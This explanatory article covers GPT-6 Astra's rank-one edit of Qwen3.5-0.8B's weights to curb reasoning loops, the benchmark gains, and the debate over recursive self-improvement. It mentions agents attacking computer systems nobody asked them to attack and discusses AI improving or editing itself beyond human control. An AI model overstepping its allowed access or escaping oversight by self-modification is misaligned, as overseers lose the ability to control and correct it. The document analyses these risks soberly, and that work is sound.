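# GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen's weights and the concern about recursive self-improvement

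## What are a model's weights, and what is recursive self-improvement?

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, had edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Astra rewrote some of the numbers inside Qwen, without training it, and raised its score on a maths test about sixfold. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, warned that successful edits like this could speed up dangerous progress, as Franzen reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026).

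The warning draws on an idea much older than language models. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, is sceptical of the MIT result but grants that there is a reason for the excitement, because a superhuman ability to improve language models could set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Whether Astra's edit has much to do with that depends partly on what a weight is and partly on what "recursive self-improvement" means, since people now use the phrase for at least three different things.

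### Weights and how training sets them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent the input, multiplies and adds them using numbers of its own, and produces a result that represents the output, such as the next word of a text or a move in a game. The network's own numbers are its weights, or parameters, and it has no separate store of rules or facts. *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, compares the weights to a mass of adjustable knobs, each of which strengthens or weakens a passing signal. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights, together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation), fully specify what the network will do with any input.

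A model's weights are hard to read, even though in principle they contain everything about its behaviour. Willison (2026) calls them "a bunch of floating point numbers" in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, and a single weight rarely has a clear meaning, unlike a named function in a computer program. The number of weights adds to the difficulty. One of the toy networks in the MIT experiments, which plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout, has 17,253 weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is tiny by the standards of current language models, has about 800 million (the "0.8B" in its name).

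Nobody types these numbers in. Developers start with random weights and let an algorithm adjust them, a procedure known as gradient training. For each batch of examples the algorithm measures the error, L. For a language model, L is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that really came next. The algorithm then computes how L would change if each weight w moved a little, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

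w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient for that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w = 2, which multiplies its input. If the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the network outputs 6. The squared error is L = (6 − 9)² = 9, and the gradient is 2 · (6 − 9) · 3 = −18. A learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 2.18, which brings the output to 6.54 and L down to about 6.05. A real training run does this repeatedly for all the weights at once. Fine-tuning and other kinds of post-training start from a finished model and use new examples, feedback or rewards, but they usually change the weights in the same way, which doesn't require anyone to know what a given weight is for.

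In the MIT experiment, reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Astra had to change the weights without writing a training loop, which is the usual method. It had to work out what a part of the network computes, or should compute, and then change the numbers accordingly. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) call this weight-space programming, and they expect language models to take over from fixed update rules such as the one above.

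Astra could still test its ideas with forward passes, which run a model on some inputs without changing it. A forward pass on its own only measures the model. In gradient training, each step also works backwards through the network to find the gradients. In the strongest attempt on Qwen, Astra had a budget of only 50 forward passes, but Franzen notes that each one was a batch that could hold hundreds of examples.

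Editing a model's weights requires access to them. Qwen3.5-0.8B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run it, and change it. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra but does not release its weights. The researchers could therefore give Astra Qwen's weights but not Astra's own.

### Inside a transformer layer

Qwen, like almost every current language model, is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") does further computation on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back. With some rescaling steps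 left out, a layer does this to the vector x:

x ← x + Attention(x)
x ← x + MLP(x)

The running vector x is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts x into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The additions matter for anyone who wants to edit a model by hand. Every block reads from the same stream and writes to it, so what an early layer adds can still affect the output twenty layers later, unless a block in between cancels it. The vector is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and each block's contribution moves it in some direction. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have found that certain directions are associated with recognisable features of the text or of the model's behaviour.

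In an MLP block, a large matrix of weights expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function damps some of them, and a final matrix turns the result into the vector that the block adds to the stream. Whatever the input, that vector is a weighted sum of the final matrix's columns. If none of the columns has any component along a given direction, the block cannot change the stream along that direction. An editor who finds an unwanted direction can therefore edit these columns and leave the rest of the network alone.

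### What the tests measure

The MIT team scored Qwen on three public tests. MATH-500 consists of 500 competition maths problems, as Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains. GSM8K has easier, primary-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. IFEval instead measures how often the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least a certain number of words or leaving out commas.

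The maths tests give credit only for the final answer, and models such as Qwen can write a long chain of reasoning before they give one. Evaluators have to limit the length of the output, and the MIT evaluation set the limit at 32,768 tokens. A model that was still reasoning at that point scored nothing on the problem. A higher score can therefore mean either that the model has become better at maths or that it reaches an answer within the limit more often.

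### From Good to "foom"

People have hoped that a machine might improve itself since AI research began. Alan Turing proposed a "child machine" that people could teach until it reached adult level, and self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where artificial intelligence got its name. Hall (2007) recounts both in *Self-improving AI* and adds that attempts to build such a system had failed so consistently over half a century that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

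The classic argument that recursive self-improvement would lead to explosive growth in machine intelligence comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* places it in a 1965 article in the series *Advances in Computers*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

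It seems to follow from the definition that such a machine could design a better one. The word "unquestionably" is harder to justify, because this does not establish how much better the new machine would be, or whether the next improvement would be harder to find than the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the argument in the 2000s, calling it recursive self-improvement, and made it more specific. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI rewrites its own cognitive functions. As it gets smarter, it gets better at rewriting them, which makes it smarter still. According to the forum thread *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky's blog post of 1 December 2008 concluded that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when turned on itself, and is very unlikely to progress at anything like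 a human pace.

Simple arithmetic shows why one might think so. Suppose the first round of improvement makes a system better by 1 unit, and each later round brings a gain r times as large as the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2. If r is 1.5, the gains are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, and they keep growing until something outside the process, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. Steady progress requires r to stay close to 1, and there is no obvious reason why it should, though r need not be constant either. Most of the later dispute is in effect about the value of r. The economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden jump by a single system in exchanges with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A later paper by Yudkowsky opens with Good's paragraph and recasts the question as one about growth rates,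 asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its thinking in becoming a better mind.

For most of this period there was little to observe. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the new code is better, but nobody has fully built one. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was confined to definitions, a survey of types and an analysis of the computational limits. This changed in the 2020s, when language models became useful to the people who build them.

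### Three things that share the name

By the spring of 2026, startups were naming themselves after recursion. TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) found "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as hard to define as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

In its loosest use, "recursive self-improvement" covers any case of one AI modifying another, such as Astra's edit of Qwen. The edit was part of a single experiment that people set up, and it changed Qwen, not Astra. Astra was no better at editing networks afterwards, and the repaired Qwen did not improve anything else. López's *La llegada de las IA con "automejora recursiva"* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, nevertheless discussed the edit under the heading of recursive self-improvement.

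More commonly, the term covers AI that contributes to the next generation of models while people direct the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant this when he wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. A plainer name for it is AI research automation. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, count any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, and treat it as a matter of degree. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing. This does create feedback, because the code helps to produce the next Claude. Toner and colleagues found that observers interpret such facts differently. Some see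 the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see a new tool under human control, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement is a closed loop in which each system builds a successor that is better at building the next one. The usual hypothetical example is each version of Claude building the next with no human involvement. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark raised this prospect in a post that Axios covered in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Helen Toner, the workshop report's lead author, described the classic definition similarly to TechCrunch, "which is really that there are no humans needed".

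These definitions combine two conditions, autonomy and compounding, and either can occur without the other. A loop with no people in it may stall after the first round if the AI cannot tell whether its own results are good or bad, according to Der Spiegel (2026). Conversely, Toner and colleagues describe an acceleration that compounds while people are still at work, as AI takes over a steadily larger share of the research. Compounding is the condition that matters for runaway progress, and autonomy is the one that matters for control.

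There is also some disagreement about the "self". The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" kind, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI changes itself and keeps its memories and goals. The post excludes mere changes to the values of the weights from the hard kind, so even an AI that edited its own weights would not qualify. That seems too narrow, since changing the weights can alter everything a model does. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes its own training data, on which ordinary gradient training then permanently updates its weights. The model takes part in changing itself, inside a loop that researchers designed. To count as recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, the changed model would also have to be better at devising the next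 change, and the one after that. Few people are measuring this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, 2026), a survey, identifies measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the field's most neglected niche.

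## What did GPT-6 Astra change in Qwen, and what was the result?

Astra's edit of Qwen is unusually easy to check. The MIT team released the complete logs of its experiments, including every prompt, every reply from Astra and all the code that Astra ran. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that an audit of all 1,125 turns confirmed that Astra had no tools beyond those each experiment allowed. Anyone can also download the edited model from RikiyaT's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*, a page under Takehi's account on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and subtract the original weights from the edited ones to see exactly what changed.

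*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which replicates the work with Claude in Astra's place, lists the Qwen edit as the last of eight experiments. In most of the others, Astra worked on toy networks, including one that drives a simulated car.

### The task and the budget

Astra's task was to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no hint about how to fix it. Small models often loop in thinking mode, the setting in which Qwen writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model repeats the same few lines, typically something like "Wait, let me reconsider", until it runs out of tokens. Alibaba warns about looping in the model card, the description it publishes with Qwen.

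So Astra did not have to discover that Qwen might loop, but it still had to confirm that loops were lowering Qwen's maths score, find where in the network they came from, and work out which weights to change.

GPT-6 Astra had a Python session with Qwen's weights loaded. It could read the weights, calculate with them and overwrite them, as 凤凰网科技 described in *GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (2026), but it could not compute gradients or write a training loop. It also had practice problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 is drawn from. It had no access to the test problems, so it could not tune its edit to them.

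Astra had a budget of 50 passes. In each pass, it changed some of Qwen's weights, let Qwen write full answers to a batch of practice problems, and compared the score with earlier ones. Each of these passes included many forward passes in the strict sense, because a language model needs one for every token it writes.

### Finding the loop direction

Astra looked through Qwen's answers to practice problems first and confirmed that many of them ended in loops. It then wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the next step from the logs. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, at each token. It averaged the vectors from the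 looping texts, averaged the vectors from the productive texts, and took the difference:

u = (m_loop − m_productive) / ‖m_loop − m_productive‖

The m's are the two averages, and dividing their difference by its length gives u a length of 1. Qwen's stream has 1,024 dimensions, but if it had two and the averages were (3, 5) for looping text and (3, 1) for productive text, the difference would be (0, 4) and u would be (0, 1).

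Both texts in a pair deal with the same problem, so subtracting one average from the other mostly cancels the topic's effect and leaves mostly the effect of repetition. The vector u is the loop direction, the direction in which Qwen's residual stream shifts when the model repeats itself. Astra found it in about 15 minutes.

Astra used only four pairs of texts, a very small sample, and made them up instead of collecting real loops from Qwen. Wang and colleagues later found that directions from such invented texts worked substantially better than directions from Qwen's own answers.

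*Self-WSP* (2026) points out that Astra computed u from Qwen's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. This matters for the claim that Astra can treat weights as readable code, because the decisive clue came from running the model on carefully chosen text, not from reading the weights. Wang and colleagues go further and class the whole edit as a form of activation steering, an established technique for changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a chosen direction.

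### From a direction to an edit

Astra traced the loop direction to the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19. Qwen has 24 layers and the count starts at 0, so both are in the second half of the stack. In Qwen, the final matrix of an MLP block, W, has 3,584 columns of 1,024 numbers each, and a list of activations, h, supplies the weighting for their sum:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

The columns w_j are fixed parts of the model. The activations h_j change from token to token and determine how much of each column the block adds.

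Every column points partly along u. To find out how much, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a single number, uᵀw_j. If this number is positive, the column pushes the stream towards looping whenever its activation is positive. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple of that component:

w_j → w_j − α(uᵀw_j)u

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Each column w_j is the sum of a part along u and a remainder r_j at right angles to u, so w_j = a_j u + r_j, where a_j = uᵀw_j. The edit leaves r_j alone and replaces a_j with (1 − α)a_j. The part along u disappears at α = 1, and at α = 2 it changes sign but keeps its size. Astra settled on α = 6, which multiplies that part by −5.

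For example, a column that had a component of +0.2 along the loop direction u now has a component of 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = −1.0. If its activation at some token is 0.5, the column used to add +0.1 along u and now adds −0.5. If the activation is 0, the column adds nothing along u, either before or after the edit.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) compared the released model with the original and found that the formula with α = 6 accounts for almost the entire difference. In Syed's words, the signal is "flipped and amplified, not removed". Many descriptions of the experiment understate this change by saying that Astra "subtracted" or "removed" the loop direction.

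The large overshoot probably helps because the edit changes only a few columns, which now push strongly against u while the rest of the network keeps writing along it as before. Syed's measurements fit this explanation. On looping text, the cosine between the residual stream and u (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) fell from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 after the edit, and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19. The stream as a whole moved closer to neutral but did not reverse.

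*Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) describes a separate u for each of the two edited layers. Syed found that the two vectors are similar up to sign, with an absolute cosine of 0.85. In a space this size, 99% of random directions have an absolute cosine below 0.08 with a given vector, so the two layers share most of the same signal.

### Why the change is rank one

A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Astra's change to each layer has this form, because the formula only ever adds some amount of u to a column. A column with a_j = 0.2 changes by −1.2u, and a column with a_j = −0.05 changes by +0.3u. Columns that Astra left alone change by 0 times u. If v is the list of these amounts, with v_j = −α(uᵀw_j) for the edited columns and 0 for the others, the change to the matrix is

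ΔW = uvᵀ

and at each token the edit adds (v · h)u to the stream. It cannot move the stream in any other direction, although later layers respond to the shift and may change many other things.

The strength of the push, v · h, depends on how active the edited columns are at that moment, which makes the edit selective. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration that runs both versions of Qwen in a browser, shows the push growing to between two and four times its usual size inside a loop. When TabbyML ran the edited weights over text from the original model's loops, about 15.9% of the tokens in the loops had a probability below 90%, against 0.4% with the original weights. Even a slightly lower probability of repeating, over many tokens in a row, gives the model many chances to leave a loop that it would otherwise almost certainly continue. However, TabbyML looked at only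 four loops and describes the result as "correlation, not proof".

Rank one also means that the edit is simpler than the count of changed weights suggests. Astra edited 64 columns in each layer, and each column has 1,024 entries:

64 × 1,024 = 65,536 weights per layer
65,536 × 2 layers = 131,072 weights

Writing down the change to a layer takes only u (1,024 numbers) and the 64 nonzero entries of v, or 2,176 numbers for both layers. The 131,072 changed weights are 0.016% of 800 million. Syed gives 0.015% because Qwen's full count is 873 million weights. The released file differs from the original in slightly fewer places, 130,188, because Qwen stores its weights at limited precision and rounding erased some of the smallest changes.

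### Trial and error

The formula leaves two choices open: which columns to edit and how large α should be. Astra settled both by experiment. Barry took these scores on practice problems from the logs:

| What Astra did to the two layers | Practice score |
|---|---|
| No edit | about 9% |
| Removed the loop component from all columns (α = 1) | 33% |
| Reversed it in all columns (α = 2) | 43% |
| Reversed and doubled it in all columns (α = 3) | 48% |
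| Used a random direction in place of u | 12.5% |
| Reversed it at five times its size in 64 columns per layer (α = 6) | 55% |

Removing the loop direction more than tripled accuracy, while the random edit left it close to where it started. The random direction is the most informative row because it suggests that the gain came from removing the loop direction specifically, rather than from disturbing the model in any way at all.

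The steady climb from α = 1 to α = 3 also suggests that the strength of the push matters. The evidence for the last step, from every column to 64 columns, is weaker because Astra tested each edit on a fresh batch of problems, so some of the gap between 48% and 55% could be luck. If each batch had 200 problems, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 5 points. Editing fewer columns still made sense because Astra picked the 64 that wrote the most along u on looping text, which concentrates the push on loops and disturbs productive reasoning less.

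After Astra had the main idea, most of its effort went into choosing the columns and the strength by trial and error. This search took about 8 hours and 28 forward passes, and Astra froze the edit after about 10 hours. It used its last 17 passes to retest the frozen edit. According to Franzen, the whole attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service outage to end.

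### The scores before and after

The MIT team then tested both versions of Qwen on problems that Astra had never seen, with thinking mode on and the same sampling settings for each:

| Measure | Original Qwen | Edited Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval accuracy | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

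Chance does not explain these large effects. The team collected four answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A Hugging Face engineer also rebuilt the edited model from the logs and repeated the evaluation, and the rebuilt model scored 51.0%.

The change in the last row explains most of the changes in the others. Before the edit, 7.0% of Qwen's answers to MATH-500 finished within the token limit, and afterwards 66.9% did. Finished answers rose by about 60 points and accuracy by about 40, or roughly two more correct answers for every three more that finished. The two measures don't match exactly, partly because Syed lists the MIT scores under a rule that credits a correct boxed answer even if the model then runs out of tokens. The rule makes only a small difference. In Syed's own run of the edited model, accuracy was 55.7% under that rule and 52.1% when only finished answers counted.

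Qwen's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, roughly tripled, even though Astra had practised only on maths. Endless reasoning loops make a model fail at both kinds of task, so stopping them helps with more than maths.

Qwen's low starting scores depend on the test settings. Thinking mode was on, and the temperature, which controls how far the model strays from its most probable next token, was 0.6, although the model card recommends 1.0. A presence penalty of 1.5 made tokens less likely once they had appeared in an answer, which should discourage repetition, but Qwen still looped. The 7.9% is accurate for these settings but understates how much maths Qwen can do, since Yang and colleagues got 48.6% from the original model just by turning thinking mode off.

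The edited model still needs many tokens to answer. In Syed's run, its median answer was 23,000 tokens long, and its score dropped to 27.5% with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and to 6.7% with a limit of about 4,000. It reaches an answer much more often than before the edit, but a third of its answers still run out of tokens.

### Smaller budgets

The 50-pass attempt was the most successful of several. With a budget of 25 forward passes, Astra's edit brought MATH-500 to only 14.1% and IFEval to 39.9%, below the 49.0% Astra achieved on IFEval with 10 passes.

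On IFEval, the scores fell before they rose as the budget grew, which is not what we would expect if more testing reliably led to better edits. Maier points out that Astra had only one run at each budget, so these figures can't separate the effect of more passes from chance. Astra may find a good direction early in one run and spend its passes on a bad one in another. It can reach 48.1% on this task, but a second run with 50 passes might have ended well above or well below that.

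### An obstacle or a missing ability

The team also gave Astra Gemma 3 270M, a Google language model with about 270 million weights. Unlike Qwen, Gemma rarely loops. It scored 6.8% before any edit, close to Qwen's 7.9%, and Astra could raise its score only to 7.7%.

Qwen and Gemma began with almost the same score, but for different reasons. Qwen could solve many of the problems but seldom finished an answer, while Gemma usually finished but was wrong. Takehi and colleagues conclude that editing the weights could remove an obstacle that hid an existing ability but could not add a new one. In a line that Syed quotes, they write that the Qwen edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

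This conclusion is modest for a post that also predicts that language models will soon optimise neural networks directly, and the evidence supports it well for Qwen. The Gemma result is a fair control, because it shows that Astra could not raise a low maths score at will. It is weaker evidence about what weight editing can do in general, because Gemma has only about a third as many weights as Qwen and may have too little capacity for competition maths, whatever the method. In other experiments Astra wrote small game-playing networks from scratch, so it can put a new ability into weights when it can work out the whole algorithm in advance. Nobody knows how to write out an algorithm for solving maths problems in words, which is why developers train language models to do it.

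## Why was the experiment called a step toward recursive self-improvement?

Stopping a small model's loops is a much smaller task than building a successor, but López connected the two on 3 November, the day after the MIT team published. The connection rests on a statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay Anthropic's chief executive had published seven weeks earlier.

López begins with the essay, in which Amodei called for slower development of frontier models, and quotes his statement that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. López defines the term as a language model's ability to develop, on its own, new models more advanced than itself. López grants that no company has publicly shown this in the strict sense, but calls it an unexpected turn ("un giro inesperado") that Astra changed how another model works. López thinks the danger is that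 people will find it much harder to evaluate and control how frontier models evolve.

López argues that the industry was already moving toward recursive self-improvement and that the MIT result looks like a further step. The article's title, which refers to the "arrival" of AIs that have recursive self-improvement, is bolder than that argument. To judge the argument, we need to know what Amodei meant and whether Astra's edit is the same kind of thing.

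### What Amodei meant

In the English original, which López translated faithfully into Spanish, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He called this recursive self-improvement and added that "it is starting to happen across the industry".

Amodei was describing AI that speeds up the making of the next models, and his statement allows for people to stay involved. The definition López adds is narrower, because it requires the model to work autonomously and to produce something better than itself. So recursive self-improvement can have begun across the industry in Amodei's sense even though no company has shown it in López's.

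Amodei's essay links at this point to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses "recursive self-improvement" in the strict sense. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results, or AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second, which is also the one that fits Amodei's description.

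Journalists had already blurred the difference between AI that helps to speed up AI research and AI that improves itself autonomously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) uses "a process known as recursive self-improvement" to refer to the first kind. The same article reports Jack Clark's prediction that by the end of 2028 people will probably be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself, and it will do so completely autonomously.

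Amodei was more precise on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The word "full" makes the two essays consistent, since a partial form can have begun while the full form is still preventable. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the 14 days are also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law.

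Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, so it would cover a weight edit as well as a training run if the aim was a more capable future model. Repairing Qwen3.5-0.8B hardly has that aim.

Recursive self-improvement was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't call for a halt to training. López's warning about control resembles Amodei's warning that recursive self-improvement, "left unchecked", "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". But Amodei was worried about the speed of AI development as a whole, and he wrote before anyone had heard of Astra's edit, so his essay isn't evidence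 about whether editing weights adds to the danger.

### What commentators hoped for and feared

The MIT team's announcement on X drew more than 5.5 million views in about 14 hours, according to 凤凰网科技. Rikiya Takehi, one of the four researchers, wrote that models may come to treat raw weights "like readable, editable code", and predicted that language models would soon optimise weights natively. His colleague Alex Zhang suggested that they could fill in the weights of new architectures. Yuchen Jin of Databricks and Chandan Singh of Voyage AI, who had no part in the research, were also optimistic, Franzen reported, but Maxime Fournes of PauseAI feared that it could speed up dangerous progress.

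Other journalists were more careful than López. Baba Aissa (2026) presented the results as debatable in *« Étrangement doués »*, an article on the French site Numerama, and asked whether they were enough to correct an AI without retraining it. Like López, Parolari (2026) linked the experiment to Amodei's essay in *Una IA consiguió que otra resolviera seis veces más problemas matemáticos*, but wrote that it does not show Astra designing ever more intelligent generations of models on its own.

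The claims differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

| Claim | Who made it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | | |
| Developers can repair faults without retraining | Franzen; Parolari | Measured for two faults; extrapolation for others |
| Teams short of computing power get cheap repairs | 凤凰网科技 | Extrapolation; the savings are unknown |
| Models that read weights well make good auditors | 凤凰网科技 | Extrapolation from mixed results |
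| Language models will soon optimise weights natively | Takehi and colleagues | Extrapolation, with an analogy to code |
| Language models could fill in the weights of new architectures | Zhang | Extrapolation |
| **Risks** | | |
| Weight editing speeds up dangerous progress | Fournes | Extrapolation |
| Models may eventually modify themselves | Franzen | Extrapolation at the time; a measured result since |
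| Owners of closed models gain power over open ones | 凤凰网科技 | Unequal access is a fact; the rest is extrapolation |
| Frontier models become harder to evaluate and control | López | Extrapolation |

### How strong is the case for the benefits?

Astra also repaired a small network that drives a simulated car, which has to back up before it can jump a ramp. Maier reports that the network failed in all 256 episodes before the repair and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes after a single edit to 3.5% of its weights. Both this repair and the Qwen repair had large, well-measured effects, but two faults are a small sample, and, as Parolari points out, the researchers did not check whether the procedure works on models and problems in general.

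凤凰网科技 goes further and predicts that improving small models will cost less. Teams usually do this by fine-tuning or by distillation (training on a larger model's outputs), and both take computing power. If teams could instead pay for a request to a model like Astra to repair a model the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B, Chinese companies would have what 凤凰网科技 calls a small path around the blockade on computing power.

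The attempt on Qwen took most of a day, not a single request. 凤凰网科技 acknowledges that diagnosis and checking still take resources, and Franzen notes that the researchers have not established any savings over conventional training. Such a repair may not need a frontier model either, since Barry later replaced most of Astra's search with a standard optimisation method that ran in minutes. Using Astra would also mean relying on a model that an American company controls, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of getting around a blockade.

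凤凰网科技 also expects whoever is best at reading models to have the strongest position in auditing them for safety. The MIT results on this are mixed. Maier recounts that Astra failed in all four attempts to pick out a sycophantic model, one inclined to tell users what they want to hear, when it had only the weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right about all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

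The most ambitious of these claims is that language models will soon optimise weights natively. Takehi and colleagues argue that a model able to reason about weights should do better than the small, fixed optimisers researchers have built so far, such as the widely used Adam, which encode simplistic assumptions. This is plausible as a general pattern, but their evidence comes from toy networks and one repaired language model.

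Takehi's comparison with code makes the prediction sound more natural than it is, since trained weights are much harder to read than code. Goedecke compares weights to compiled programs instead. A language model can tweak a finished program's machine code, but changing the source code and recompiling is better, and the equivalent for a neural network is training. Neither analogy is evidence, because each depends on an assumption about how well anyone can understand trained weights.

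Later in November, Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* reported something close to a test of Zhang's idea. A language model wrote a program that filled large tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. The tables were built without gradient training and account for more than 97% of the new model's stored data. Gradient descent then trained a network of 103 million weights that reads the tables. The finished model had a perplexity of 46.4 on unseen text, against 52.1 for a comparable model without tables (lower perplexity means better prediction). A language model can therefore supply most of the stored numbers in a new design, although ordinary training still had to produce the network that uses them.

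### How strong is the case for the risks?

Franzen and Fournes predict much the same thing but feel differently about it. Franzen writes that weight editing could accelerate AI development by letting capable models modify other models, which is close to what Fournes fears. For this to happen, edits would have to improve models in ways that ordinary training cannot, or do so much faster or more cheaply. Astra did not raise Gemma's maths score by more than a point, which is evidence against this so far. If edits can only remove faults, they will save developers some work but will improve the best models only if those models also have hidden faults. The best models may well have some, but nobody has shown that a method like Astra's would find them.

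On 2 November, Franzen also suggested that models might eventually modify themselves. Seventeen days later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported a measured result in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the model that Astra repaired, access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems. It could run code and test its edits but not train. In its best session, the model raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 maths problems that it had not seen. Like the model that Astra repaired, it had been failing some problems because it got stuck repeating itself. On one problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times before it ran out of tokens.

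Fan and colleagues started every session from the original weights, so an improved model never made the next edit. In five of the eight sessions behind the main result, the model withdrew its edit and stayed as it was. The experiment therefore had a model edit itself but left out the recursive part, in which improvements could compound from one session to the next.

凤凰网科技 raises a different risk, the concentration of power. A closed American model diagnosed and rewrote an open Chinese one, and nobody can do the reverse. If this continues, 凤凰网科技 warns, a few companies could decide what counts as a correct model and have the privilege of rewriting everyone else's, a kind of "intelligence hegemony". On this view, safety reviews should examine the relationships between models as well as each model separately.

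凤凰网科技 also explains why the word "hegemony" is premature. The method removes obstacles without adding abilities, companies that release their weights have chosen to give up some control, and small teams that work with open models may gain the most. Astra worked on a copy, so Alibaba's own Qwen is unchanged.

The inequality is mainly in access, because open models have some of the same skills. Willison found that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on a laptop, could interpret the weights of one of the MIT team's toy networks. The model that edited itself in Fan and colleagues' work is also open. However good open models become, they can't edit Astra while OpenAI keeps its weights private.

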